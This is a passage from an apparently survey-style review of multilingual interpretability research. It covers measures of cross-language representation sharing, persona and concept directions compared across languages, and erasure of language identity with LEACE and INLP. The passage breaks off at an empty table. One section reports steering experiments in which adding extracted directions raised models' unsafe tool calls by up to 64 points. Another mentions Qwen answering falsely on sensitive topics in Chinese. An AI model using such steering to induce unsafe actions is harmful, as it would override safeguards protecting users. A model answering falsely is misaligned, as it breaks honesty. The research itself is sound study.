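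Whitening, which doesn't identify any language directions, raised multilingual BERT's retrieval accuracy from 37.5% to 45.1%. Xie and colleagues reached a similar 44.6% by projection. The comparison somewhat favors whitening, because Hämmerl and colleagues fitted it to the test sentences, while Xie and colleagues used separate web text. Still, better retrieval after a correction isn't enough to show that the correction worked by removing language identity.

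### Four measures in 21 decoder models

Much of this evidence comes from encoders, whereas most chat models are decoder-only. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 decoder-only base models from five families, with between 125 million and 14 billion parameters. They ran 1,012 sentences through each model in ten languages and compared four measures of how much the languages share:

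- CKA, described earlier, compares two languages' tables of sentence activations.
- ANC (average neuron-wise correlation) correlates each neuron's values across translated sentences, takes the absolute values and averages them over all neurons.
- Mixture dominance keeps the leading principal components that contain 98% of the variance and fits a normal distribution to each language there. It counts the tokens that fit another language's distribution better than their own.
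- ILO (interlingual local overlap) finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and scores how well they mix languages.

As an outside check, Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks, such as reading comprehension and topic classification, and then tested it in the other languages. The last column gives the average score on those tests. The random-pair cosine is the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen tokens.

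| Model | Random-pair cosine | CKA | ANC | Mixture dominance | ILO | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

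The raw cosine does not show whether a model shares representations across languages. It is 0.99 both in OPT, which Meta trained almost entirely on English, and in Qwen3, which Alibaba trained on 119 languages and dialects.

### Where the language signal sits

XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B have the same mixture dominance score, although XGLM transfers much better between languages. To find out why, Holmström and colleagues trained linear probes to identify which of the ten languages an activation came from. Probes on the full activations were at least 96% accurate in every layer of every model.

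In the larger BLOOM models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two principal components, the minimum the procedure keeps, captured at least 98% of the variance in the layers where mixture dominance was highest. The accuracy of a language probe limited to those components fell to about 9% in the middle layers (chance is 10%), while a probe on the remaining components reached 99% or more. Tokens seemed to fit other languages' distributions because the measure had discarded nearly all the information that distinguishes the languages. In OPT and XGLM, the variance was spread over hundreds or thousands of components, so the measure kept the language information and its score stayed close to zero.

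Holmström and colleagues say that language identity is "relocated" to the discarded directions, but the probe results can be explained without any such move. If two directions with enormous variance appear in a middle layer, the number of components kept by the 98% cutoff falls from hundreds to two, and language identity is discarded even if it stays where it was.

Deleting the leading principal components, a common remedy for anisotropy, could remove most of the variance in these models and still leave language almost perfectly readable. To remove language, researchers should instead find the language subspace from the differences between language means, even when those differences make up a tiny share of the total variance.

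### Centering and the neighbourhood measure

Holmström and colleagues also computed ILO after subtracting the mean over all tokens and languages. Each model's highest score across layers changed by at most 0.010, and by 0.003 on average. As with the outlier dimension in XLM-R, the shared component had inflated the cosines but had little effect on which tokens were nearest.

Centering changed the scores more, by up to 0.127, when the tokens of each sentence were averaged first. This fits Mitra and Kumar's formula for averaged tokens.

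This correction is global centering, so it leaves every language offset in place. Suppose a model's Turkish activations were an exact copy of its English ones plus a large constant vector. Each Turkish token's nearest neighbours would be other Turkish tokens, and ILO would show little sharing between the two languages. After per-language centering, the two sets of activations would match exactly. Reporting ILO with both global and per-language centering would be useful, because the gap between the two scores would show how much of the separation comes from a constant offset.

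### Which measures track transfer

Across the 21 models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.90 for ILO, 0.84 for ANC, 0.52 for mixture dominance and 0.14 for CKA. Controlling for model size hardly changed the first three and raised CKA's only to 0.29.

The models come from only five families, which differ in their training data and architecture, so Holmström and colleagues also tested whether each measure tracked transfer within families. Only ILO did so clearly (p = 0.014). ANC's high correlation came mainly from differences between families.

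Even ILO has a clear exception. XGLM-7.5B has the lowest ILO score of the five XGLM models (0.238) but the highest average transfer score (about 0.60). The ten languages are also relatively well resourced, so it is an open question whether ILO works for a language like Swahili in a model trained on little of it.

CKA didn't track transfer on any of the five tasks, and all 21 models scored between 0.58 and 0.73. BLOOM-560M scored higher than Qwen3-8B despite transferring far worse. Holmström and colleagues attribute this to the shared direction of the narrow cone, but the version of CKA they used first subtracts each language's mean, which removes any constant vector.

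CKA's weighting of high-variance directions seems a more likely cause. ANC uses the same sentence averages and is also unaffected by their means, but it weights every neuron equally. If a few directions vary enormously, CKA mostly measures whether those directions agree, and per-language centering can't correct for that.

Chat training may also change these measurements. In BLOOM-560M, instruction tuning raised the highest ILO score from 0.25 to 0.37 and mixture dominance from 0.21 to 0.84. The changes were modest in BLOOM-7.1B and Qwen3-8B, so large changes may be confined to smaller models. Measuring the chat version directly is safer than relying on results from its base model.

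### Arrangement and use

Evidence from outside the model supports the idea that languages share some arrangement of meanings. Many languages use one word for both bark and skin, or for both lying down and sleeping. Mathewson found that concept pairs sharing a word in at least three language families had an average cosine of 0.37 within a language, compared with 0.29 for pairs that never share a word in the database. The result was almost the same when he counted only languages with different words for the two concepts. NLLB-200 therefore places concepts such as bark and skin relatively close together even in languages that have separate words for them.

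However, measurements like these don't show that the model uses the arrangement when it translates or answers a question. A probe can find information that later layers ignore, and a researcher can calculate the distance between two activations whether or not the model uses it.

The correlation between ILO and transfer is more closely tied to model behaviour, but it compares different models, so training on more varied multilingual text could raise both scores without one causing the other. Chang and colleagues' experiment on XLM-R provides more direct evidence. When they shifted activations from one language's mean towards another's, the model began to predict words in the second language.

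## Comparisons of concept directions extracted separately in each language

Studies of translated words and sentences measure how similarly a model arranges many meanings in different languages. Someone who wants to use an English direction on Swahili text needs to know whether the direction for one concept is the same in both languages. The obvious test is to extract the direction once from English text and once from Swahili text, then compute the cosine between the two. Each extraction contrasts texts in a single language, so the language offset cancels and cannot be the cause of a low cosine.

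### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues did this for the Assistant Axis, the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's usual assistant persona from the roles the model can play. They asked the model 50 questions, such as how to maintain friendships, first with no system prompt and then in each of 30 roles. Another model scored how fully each answer stayed in role, and they kept only answers with the top score. They compared the resulting contrast directions at layer 32.

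The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743 over 30 languages. It averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. These groups are based on each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text.

The repeat runs described earlier show that noise accounts for very little of the Swahili gap. The noise ceiling, the cosine two extractions would have if their underlying directions were identical, is √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93 for English and Swahili. Dividing the measured cosine by this ceiling gives a corrected cosine of 0.378/0.93 ≈ 0.41 (this reference's own arithmetic). Yoo and colleagues report repeat runs only for these two languages, but if Spanish is about as reliable as English, its corrected cosine is 0.94, which is close to a shared direction.

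The choice of roles doesn't seem to matter much in English, where the axis from 30 roles had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with a published axis from a much larger set of roles. There is no equivalent check for Swahili.

Comparing every language only with English slightly understates how much the languages share. Leaving out Chinese, which is unusual, the other 29 languages have a mean cosine of 0.785 with one another and about 0.75 with English. If each axis is one common direction plus a part specific to that language, the cosine between two languages is the product of their cosines with the common direction. Those cosines would be about 0.89 for a typical language in this group and 0.84 for English, so English is not the language closest to the common direction. One possible reason is that the other languages all used prompts translated by the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the English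 prompts were the originals. Swahili would still have a cosine of only about 0.45 with the common direction.

### Why the low-resource directions diverge

Centering can't close the Swahili gap. The gap could come from the interaction residual, which would mean the model represents the persona differently in Swahili. It could also come from the translations, the answers or a language leak.

A second experiment by Yoo and colleagues helps to narrow this down. They also extracted persona vectors, which contrast the assistant with five roles from the far end of the axis, and they report the average length of these vectors and their average cosine with the English one. One can use those two numbers to split each vector into a part along the English direction and a part perpendicular to it. The last two columns below are this reference's own calculations, and they are approximate because they combine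 averages over several languages.

| Languages | Cosine with English | Length | Part along English | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.918 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Medium-resource | 0.860 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| Low-resource | 0.713 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The component perpendicular to the English direction is almost the same size in all three groups, while the component along it shrinks by more than half. Low-resource languages have low cosines mainly because the model separates the assistant from the roles less strongly along the direction they share with English, so a language-specific component of ordinary size makes up more of the vector. As described earlier, the cosine falls because the two classes are closer together.

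Weak role-playing could produce this pattern. Answers stayed fully in role 82% of the time in high-resource languages, 68% in medium-resource ones and 38% in low-resource ones. When Yoo and colleagues dropped the filter and averaged all answers, the rank correlation between cosine and Common Crawl share stayed at 0.774. So the unequal number of usable answers isn't the cause, but the low-resource answers may still have been less vivid. Under the judge's instructions, an answer can get the top score if it plays the role without mentioning being an AI, so a fairly bland portrayal of a shaman in Swahili might qualify.

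Poor translation would have a similar effect. No native speaker checked the prompts. A clumsy Swahili instruction to act as a hedonist could easily produce a weaker hedonist persona, and repeat runs wouldn't reveal the problem.

The cosine also tended to be lower for languages with more tokens per character. This rank correlation (−0.875) was stronger than the one with Common Crawl share. In a joint regression, both remained significant, with weights of similar size (0.485 for share and −0.429 for tokens). The languages with little web text are mostly the ones that the tokenizer splits into small pieces, so it is hard to say how much of the trend is due to training data alone.

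Language leakage seems less likely to be the main cause. It would add a component to the axis, and that component should be largest in the languages where the model most often switches out of the prompt's language. If those are mostly low-resource languages, the orthogonal component should be larger in them, but it isn't. Some leakage is still possible, because Yoo and colleagues don't report checking the language of the answers they used.

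The extraction method also affects the result. In low-resource languages, the axis and the persona vector from the same language had an average cosine of only 0.596, about as low as the 0.577 between those languages' axes and the English one. Two reasonable ways of extracting the "assistant direction" from one language can therefore give directions that differ about as much as those from two different languages. The persona vectors also agreed better across languages than the axes did, so a single cosine such as 0.577 reflects the extraction method as well as the concept.

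Yoo and colleagues also looked for words that the model tends to produce when its activations move along each axis. Their method selected "recommendations" first in 15 of the 31 languages and "policies" first in another 11, which suggests that the axes have some content in common. However, another version of the analysis found German erotic vocabulary at the role-playing end in 28 languages. That vocabulary has no obvious connection to playing a biologist or a parent, so the word lists are loose evidence at best.

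### The Chinese exception

Chinese has plenty of training text, but its axis has a cosine of only 0.62 with the English axis. It is also the longest of the 31 axes, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 for English. The same split gives a part of 17.5 along the English axis and 22.1 at right angles to it. Chinese therefore diverges from English for a different reason than Swahili does. The shared part is still strong, but the Chinese axis has a large extra component.

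Yoo and colleagues suggest that this component reflects rule-following, since Qwen models decline or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. This is plausible but untested. The role-playing end of the Chinese axis is associated with informal English words such as "guys", "funny" and "really". These words could reflect a casual style, or some of the Chinese role-playing answers may have contained English, which would lengthen the axis in this way. Running a language identifier over the saved answers would be an easy way to check for English.

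As in Qwen, the cosine with English rose with a language's Common Crawl share in Gemma 2 27B (rank correlation 0.834) and, less strongly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

### Direction and position

The direction of each language's axis is a separate question from where that language's ordinary state lies on the English axis. Let v be the English axis scaled to length 1. The ordinary state in language ℓ has the position

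v·m + v·λ_ℓ + v·d_ℓ

where d_ℓ is what remains of the ordinary state's mean activation after subtracting m and λ_ℓ. The language offset hasn't cancelled here, because nothing from the same language has been subtracted.

Yoo and colleagues found that this position is lower in lower-resource languages (rank correlation 0.831 with Common Crawl share). An offset alone could produce this, as with the English minimum discussed earlier. Suppose the English assistant is at 10 and the English roles average −10, while another language's assistant is at 4. If that language's roles average −16, the whole language has shifted by 6, and its assistant is as far from its roles as the English assistant is. But if they average −10, its assistant is closer to them than in English.

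The persona vectors suggest that at least some of the narrowing is real, because the distance between the assistant and the roles along the English direction falls from 16.0 to 6.3. But the roles could have moved towards the assistant, rather than the assistant towards the roles.

The Chinese axis is the least aligned with English among the high-resource languages, yet Chinese's ordinary state is closer to the English assistant end than that of any other non-English language. This closeness may be partly because Chinese activations are the longest on average (184, compared with 123 for Greek), and lengthening an activation with a positive position on a fixed direction moves it further along that direction. Dividing the axis lengths by the average activation length lowered their correlation with Common Crawl share from 0.904 to 0.820, and the positions need the same adjustment.

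As a further check, Yoo and colleagues compared the ordinary states directly and found that each language's cosine similarity with English also rises with its share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.865). Cutting every answer to its first 96 tokens made little difference. But because these are raw centroids that still contain the grand mean and the language offset, they are weak evidence that the persona itself differs.

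### Grammaticality probes and their accuracy at home

A noise ceiling protects against mistaking a badly measured direction for a language-specific one. Studies that train probes can guard against the same mistake by checking each probe's accuracy in the language it was trained on.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained a separate probe for each of 17 languages to detect subject–verb agreement errors from XGLM-1.7B's middle-layer activation at the verb. The training sentences came in pairs that differed only in the error. Rahbar then tested each probe on sentences in the other 16 languages. Accuracy fell as the syntax of the training and test languages became less similar, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered language pairs.

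That is weak evidence that grammaticality directions diverge as languages do, because the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic didn't work in their own languages either. Their accuracies were 0.375, 0.433, 0.493 and 0.497 (guessing would give 0.5). Hindi's score is odd, since a useless probe should score about 0.5, not well below it. These four languages are also among the five most distant from the rest. Across all 17 languages, probes' accuracy in their own language fell with average distance, with an even stronger correlation of −0.74.

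Leaving out the four failed probes weakens the correlation between transfer and distance to −0.47, which halves the variance it explains. When Rahbar resampled the remaining 13 languages, the 95% interval ran from −0.77 to +0.18, though a permutation test still gave evidence of a relationship (p = 0.025). But excluding those four languages also removes most of the very distant ones, and a narrower range of distances weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar concludes that the design can't distinguish the effect of poor probes from the effect of languages diverging, which seems right.

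A shortage of training data doesn't explain the failures. Sixteen of the 17 languages had 180 training examples each, and Basque, with only 163, reached 0.755. The failed probes' directions also still affected the model's behaviour. For all 17 source languages, adding the probe's direction to the activations made the model favour grammatical sentences in other languages more, on average, than adding a random direction of equal size did.

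The language offset can't help a probe tell the two sentences in a pair apart, because both are in the same language. But it can lower transfer accuracy, because the probe uses the same threshold for both languages. The English probe could rank every Turkish pair correctly and still label both sentences grammatical. Standardising the features with Turkish statistics would prevent this, as would checking only whether the grammatical sentence scores higher than the ungrammatical one. Otherwise, transfer accuracy depends on both the probe's direction and the position of the Turkish sentences relative to the threshold.

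Rahbar also warns that language pairs aren't independent observations, since each of the 17 languages appears in 32 of the 272 pairs. The benefit of adding another language's direction seemed to shrink with distance, with p = 0.0006 when the pairs were treated as independent. Shuffling the languages instead gave p = 0.155. The Assistant Axis comparison has a milder version of this problem. Its 30 languages aren't 30 independent tests of the effect of training data, because some are related, including Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Marathi and Gujarati. Yoo and colleagues controlled for each language's lexical distance from English, but that doesn't account for how closely the other languages are related to one another.

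### Tool-calling directions from few examples

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, extracted directions for unsafe tool calls, such as a request to filter out job candidates who went to public schools. They used 35 harmful scenarios in Portuguese, English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, and three models with eight or nine billion parameters. For each scenario, they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt and the fraction z of four responses that contained an unsafe call. The direction in one language is proportional to

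Σ (z_i − z̄) h_i

where z̄ is that language's average fraction. The weights z_i − z̄ sum to zero, so the grand mean and the language offset both cancel. The activations come from before the answer, which makes a language leak less likely.

Portuguese and Spanish had the most similar directions in every model, with cosines from 0.83 to 0.95. The lowest cosines, between English and Hindi, ranged from 0.41 to 0.82. The difference seems to reflect linguistic distance, though the amount of data may explain some of it. A compressed copy of Qwen3.5-9B produced only 55 unsafe responses to the 35 scenarios: 22 in Hindi, 11 in Portuguese, 10 in Spanish, 8 in Chinese and 4 in English. The original model produced even fewer. A direction that depends on four responses is bound to be noisy, and the English direction also transferred worst in this model.

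The labelled behaviour may also differ between languages. If the model breaks the rules about job candidates in English and about privacy in Hindi, the two directions will reflect different scenarios, even if the model represents unsafe tool calls identically in both languages.

Bonás and colleagues pooled all five languages and found a cosine of 0.98 between the direction based on the original model's responses and the one based on the compressed copy's. Both directions use the same activations from the same scenarios, so this cosine isn't a noise ceiling for comparing languages. Extracting each language's direction separately from two halves of the scenarios and comparing the results would give a noise ceiling, though it might be quite low with only 17 or 18 scenarios in each half.

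A higher cosine didn't mean a larger effect on behaviour. Ministral-3-8B had the most similar directions (mean cosine 0.90), but adding a direction from another language raised its unsafe calls by only about 6 percentage points. The rise was 64 points in Qwen3.5-9B, slightly more than the 59 points from a language's own direction, and 14 points in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 24 from a language's own direction. Bonás and colleagues had to add the directions at a much lower strength in Ministral to keep its ordinary tool use intact, which probably accounts for much of the difference between models.

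In Llama-3.1-70B, a control direction built from shuffled labels raised unsafe calls by 46.5 points, more than the 27.5 points from the direction carried over from the smaller Llama model. Random directions had almost no effect. The shuffled labels may have worked because harmful scenarios differ from one another along a few strong directions, which almost any weighted average of the scenarios would pick up. This could also raise the cosines between languages, so it would be useful to measure the cosine between two languages' directions when both are built from the same shuffled labels.

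### Ratings of valence and arousal

Some concepts may be shared across languages more than others. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal (how stirring it is) and dominance (how much control it suggests). They used people's ratings of English, Polish and French words to find the direction in which the ratings rise fastest in each language.

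The study used static word embeddings, in which every word has one fixed vector, rather than a language model's activations. The three sets of vectors were trained separately and had already been rotated into a common space. A cosine therefore measures similarity after alignment, and a poor rotation would lower it for every concept. The language offset cancels because the method subtracts each language's mean from both the vectors and the ratings.

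The table gives 95% intervals for the cosines.

| Languages | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Polish | 0.87–0.89 | 0.79–0.82 | 0.64–0.72 |
| English–French | 0.69–0.80 | 0.64–0.73 | no French ratings |
| Polish–French | 0.64–0.75 | 0.65–0.74 | no French ratings |

For every language pair and concept, the real cosine was well above chance, based on 1,000 shuffles of the ratings (p < 0.001). Sikora and colleagues conclude that valence is mostly shared, while arousal and dominance differ more. The evidence for a gap between valence and arousal comes mainly from the English and Polish pair. For Polish and French, the intervals for the two concepts are nearly identical.

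The French cosines may be lower mainly because of the smaller sample rather than the language itself. The French analysis used 993 words, compared with 3,584 for Polish and 13,541 for English, so the French directions contain about 14 times as much noise as the English ones, measured by squared length. Noise lowers the cosine. The intervals show how much the cosine would vary between samples, but they are centred on the observed value and don't correct for this reduction.

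Noise could also contribute to the gap between concepts. In English, the embeddings predicted valence ratings with a correlation of 0.73 and arousal ratings with one of 0.55. Comparing directions extracted from two random halves of each word list would give a ceiling for each concept and show whether arousal is less shared across languages or just harder to measure. The words along the remaining difference included Polish towns and Québécois surnames, so some of that difference comes from the training text.

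### Sentiment directions that may agree too well

The sentiment directions of Laurent and colleagues have the opposite problem. In Llama-3.2, the English and Javanese directions had a cosine of 0.968, although the Javanese contrast is less than 5 units long, compared with about 24 for the Chinese one. Judging by the persona vectors, a contrast that short should have a fairly low cosine with English.

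A possible explanation is the number of tokens per word. In many language models, the first token of an input has enormous values in a few coordinates, and these stay nearly constant from an early layer until close to the last. Laurent and colleagues represent each word by the average over its tokens. If negative words tend to have more tokens than positive ones, the first token counts for less in the negative average, so the difference between the averages includes a fraction of the first token's vector. If the imbalance has the same sign in two languages, their "sentiment" directions will be almost parallel, whatever the words mean.

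The lengths of the contrasts fit this account. In Llama-3.2 they reach their full size by layer 1 and stay flat until the last few layers, and Qwen-3 behaves similarly from layer 6. Laurent and colleagues take the flat profile to mean that these models treat sentiment as a fixed, global attribute. Javanese words probably split into more tokens, which would dilute the first token's contribution and shorten the contrast. This evidence doesn't prove that the high cosines are an artifact, but matching the positive and negative words by token count, or leaving out the first token, would test whether they are.

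### Layers and projected cosines

Findings on refusal directions conflict, with some languages' directions nearly parallel to the English one and others barely aligned with it. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that the layer of best alignment differs by language, so a low cosine at one fixed layer doesn't rule out a shared direction at another layer. Yoo and colleagues compared their axes at every layer and found that the gap between high- and low-resource languages narrowed in later layers but never closed.

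None of the studies compared here appears to report raw, centered and projected cosines for the same directions. For contrasts within one language, centering doesn't change the cosine, so only the projected value would add information. Yoo and colleagues could project the language subspace out of the English and Swahili axes, then repeat this with random subspaces of the same dimension. If only the language subspace raised the cosine well above 0.41, the two axes would differ mostly along directions in which the languages' means differ.

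## Experiments that erase language and test what remains

Projecting out the language subspace helps compare two concept directions only if it removes language and leaves the concept intact. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 erased language identity from models and then checked how well the models matched texts, whether a classifier could still identify the language, or what the models wrote. Erasure made one search task almost five times as successful and left another unchanged, and in two of the studies a newly trained classifier could still identify some or all of the languages almost perfectly. Most of these differences come from which texts the researchers used to fit the erasure and which task they used to test it.

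### Court summaries in a mixed-language pool

Fan and colleagues applied LEACE to summaries of Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions, each available in German, French and Italian. For each pair of languages, they kept both versions of 1,024 decisions and one randomly chosen version of each of 1,760 others. An embedding model turned these 3,808 texts into vectors. They fitted LEACE to all the vectors, with language as the label, and applied it to the same vectors. Their score, Recall@1, is the share of paired summaries whose nearest neighbour among the 3,808 is the other version of the same decision.

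The table gives Recall@1 before and after erasure for three of their ten models.

| Embedding model | German–Italian | German–French | French–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.300 → 0.852 | 0.831 → 0.983 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.596 → 0.767 | 0.968 → 0.979 |
| MiniLM | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.008 → 0.030 | 0.040 → 0.260 |

E5-large scored far below Nomic-v2 on German and Italian before erasure but above it afterwards, so its vectors must already have contained the content. MiniLM, an English model, still found almost none of the German–Italian pairs afterwards, because erasure can't add the meaning of German text to vectors that don't encode it.

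The additive model may explain why the gain is so large. If two languages are equally common, their offsets are opposite and have the same length L. These offsets add L² to the dot product of two German summaries and subtract L² from the dot product of a German summary and an Italian one. When the query is German, every German candidate therefore has an advantage of 2L² over the correct Italian one. LEACE removes this advantage by deleting the one direction in which the two language means differ. Fan and colleagues also found that Recall@1 improved more where the first principal component explained more of the variance (correlation 0.79). In the German and French summaries, that component separates the languages almost exactly.

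The set-up favours erasure in two ways. LEACE was applied to the same texts it was fitted on, where its guarantee holds exactly. The texts in both languages also describe decisions of the same court, so the difference between their means should contain little besides language.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On 444 pairs of news articles, one in English and one in Spanish, German or Chinese, E5-large's Recall@1 rose from 0.436 to 0.592. In bitext mining (finding a sentence's translation among sentences in the other language), the score of an instruction-tuned E5-large changed by less than 0.01 on 15 of 28 tasks. No score fell by more than 0.01, and the largest gain was from 0.283 to 0.500. The additive model would predict small gains, since all the candidates are in one language and none has an advantage because of its language.

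Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which LEACE gave mixed results for multilingual search. They suggest that LEACE may help less when matching a short query to a document than when matching two documents.

Fitted erasers were tested on 16 unrelated benchmarks, including legal search, news search and sentence similarity, to find out whether erasure damages embeddings for other purposes. Scores hardly changed, and the largest fall on a search task was 0.009. But these erasers removed information about a text's source, such as newspaper or congressional bill, rather than its language. Each eraser had two labels, so it deleted only one of several hundred dimensions. The result is reassuring about LEACE in general, but it doesn't establish that an eraser for 30 languages, which deletes 29 dimensions, would be as harmless.

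Their own algebra gives a reason for caution. They write an embedding as a sum of parts, in which B_z z is the content and other terms hold the language and the noise. LEACE removes the language term, but it also turns the content into P B_z z. The content part of the similarity between two documents changes from

z₀ᵀ B_zᵀ B_z z₁

to

z₀ᵀ B_zᵀ Pᵀ P B_z z₁

so two documents can become more or less similar even though neither one's content has changed. Fan and colleagues warn that this may bias similarity scores. How much it does so depends on how closely language and content are related in the data.

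### Captions in one language at a time

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found almost no effect from a similar erasure in two encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2, which place images and captions in a common space. Both encoders are much better at picking the right caption for an image when the captions are in English or French than when they are in Swahili or Telugu. A plausible explanation for this gap was that a strong language signal crowds out the content.

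They fitted LEACE to captions from the COCO image collection after a language model had translated the captions into 13 languages. Applying it removes 12 dimensions. They then tested retrieval on 1,000 images from XM3600, another collection, with captions in 11 of those languages. As a control, they removed 12 random directions instead. The table shows the percentage of images for which the encoder ranked the right caption first, averaged over six high-resource and five low-resource languages.

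| Caption embeddings | MetaCLIP-2, high | MetaCLIP-2, low | SigLIP-2, high | SigLIP-2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1 | 44.1 | 63.3 | 21.7 |
| After LEACE | 77.5 | 43.0 | 64.0 | 21.6 |
| 12 random directions removed | 78.2 | 43.6 | 63.0 | 21.8 |

The accuracy of a language classifier fell from over 99% to between 3% and 5%, below the 7.7% expected by chance. Han and colleagues report that low-resource retrieval changed by at most 1.5 points, about as much as with random directions.

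They repeated the test with INLP, which had to remove many more dimensions. Removing 12 left the language classifier's accuracy at 96% for MetaCLIP-2 and 98% for SigLIP-2, and removing 128 still left it at 47% and 50%. Low-resource retrieval in MetaCLIP-2 was 43.8% after INLP removed 128 directions, compared with 40.9% after removing 128 random ones, so the directions that identify language were, if anything, less useful for matching captions than random directions.

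Han and colleagues conclude that the linear language signal is a symptom of the gap between languages and not its cause. That seems right for this task, but the task made a null result likely. They score each language separately, so the candidate captions for an image all appear to be in the same language. Write v for the image's vector and c_j + λ for caption j. The dot product is

v·c_j + v·λ

and the second term is the same for every caption. Removing the offset can change the ranking only slightly, through the lengths of the vectors. In a pool of Swahili and English captions, the same erasure might have a large effect, as it did for the court summaries.

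LEACE removes 12 whole dimensions, not just the offset, so the result also suggests that those dimensions hold little content that matters for retrieval. The random control limits this conclusion, because losing almost any 12 of the thousand or so dimensions would be harmless.

Averaging the caption vectors from the six high-resource languages raised MetaCLIP-2's accuracy from 78.1% to 95.5%. Averaging cancels some of the offsets, but erasing the offsets didn't help, so the gain must come mostly from something else. In the additive model, averaging also shrinks the residual ε, which LEACE mostly leaves in place. The captions may also complement one another, since people wrote them separately in each language and may have mentioned different details.

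Han and colleagues then looked for the problem inside the encoder. They replaced the Swahili activation at the end-of-sequence token, from which the encoder computes the caption's vector, with the activation from the English caption of the same image. Making this replacement three blocks before the output raised Swahili retrieval in MetaCLIP-2 from 22.1% to 69.1%, almost the same as English. Using the activation from a random English caption reduced low-resource retrieval to 7.7%, so an English activation isn't enough by itself. But the replacement brings in the English caption's content as well as its language. Adding only the difference between the mean English and Swahili activations at that layer would test the language offset alone.

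### Two other retrieval methods

*LANGSAE EDITING* shows more directly the advantage that same-language texts have in a mixed pool. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an embedding as a few active features out of a large set and then reconstructs the embedding from them. Before reconstruction, the method switches off features that are active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts. In a pool of passages in ten languages, irrelevant Chinese passages originally took up 17 of the top 20 results for Chinese queries to *multilingual-e5-large*, and 5.3 after the edit. Average ranking quality, on a measure with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.536 to 0.653, while reconstruction alone gave 0.541. Like centering, the method requires a language label for each text.

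The gains in *Steering beyond Language* are harder to attribute to removing language identity. The paper's method finds 14 directions from 1,500 sentences in 15 languages by measuring how each translation deviates from the average of its group. It removes these directions from the last token's activation in several layers of a language model. With one way of prompting the model for embeddings, the score for finding translations on Tatoeba rose from 13.0 to 47.9. But the average score over 208 tasks within single languages also rose, by 6.0 to 7.3 points depending on the embedding method. Eight of the 18 languages tested were not used to find the directions.

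Every text in one language has the same offset, so the offset is unlikely to have distorted those tasks. The 14 directions may overlap with the model's highest-variance directions, and removing those can improve cosine similarity whatever they encode. *Beyond Accuracy* found such an overlap in other models. In two of its four models, ten high-variance directions found without language labels captured more of the difference between translations than ten directions built from the language means. Removing 14 high-variance directions found without translations would be a useful control.

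### Languages missing from the fit

In *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) tested how well an eraser generalizes to new languages. They fitted LEACE to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, using 2,560 sentences in each of 12 languages from two collections of translated text. They represented each sentence by an average of its tokens' activations, weighted toward later tokens. Then they applied the eraser to a third collection, FLORES+, in the same 12 languages and in six not used to fit it: German, Turkish, Dutch, Ukrainian, Indonesian and Swahili.

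In two-dimensional plots, the 12 fitted languages were thoroughly mixed after erasure, while the six new ones still formed loose clusters. In Llama, a sentence was closer after erasure to its translation than to other sentences in its own language. The vector LEACE removed was almost the same for every sentence in a language, with an average cosine close to 1. This is encouraging for contrast directions, because a vector that hardly varies within a language mostly cancels in a contrast. But if the removed vector is very long, variation that is small relative to it could still be large relative to a concept direction.

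Yamamoto and colleagues then trained a new linear classifier on one part of FLORES+ and tested it on another. Accuracy fell to about 50–80% for the fitted languages but stayed at almost 100% for the six new ones. The classifier could therefore often tell apart even the languages that looked thoroughly mixed in the plots.

They suggest two reasons for the remaining 50–80% but didn't test either. One is that FLORES+ differs from the texts used to fit LEACE. The other is that the classifier had few training examples and may have overfitted. Overfitting is a poor explanation because they scored the classifier on sentences it hadn't seen, where overfitting would lower accuracy.

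### Frozen and retrained probes

*Beyond Accuracy* reports an even clearer failure to remove language. It fits language subspaces on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, machine-translated from English into ten other languages. It then tests them on MGSM, which has 250 grade-school problems professionally translated into the same languages. The activations come from the last token of the prompt in four models with seven to nine billion parameters.

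The study uses two kinds of language probe. A frozen probe is trained on the original activations and tested on the projected ones. A retrained probe is trained on projected activations and tested on other projected ones. All translations of a problem stay on the same side of the train-test split.

The table shows frozen-probe accuracy (%) after removing ten directions at one middle layer. Retrained probes reached 100% in all these cases.

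| Model | Directions from language means | High-variance directions, no labels | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
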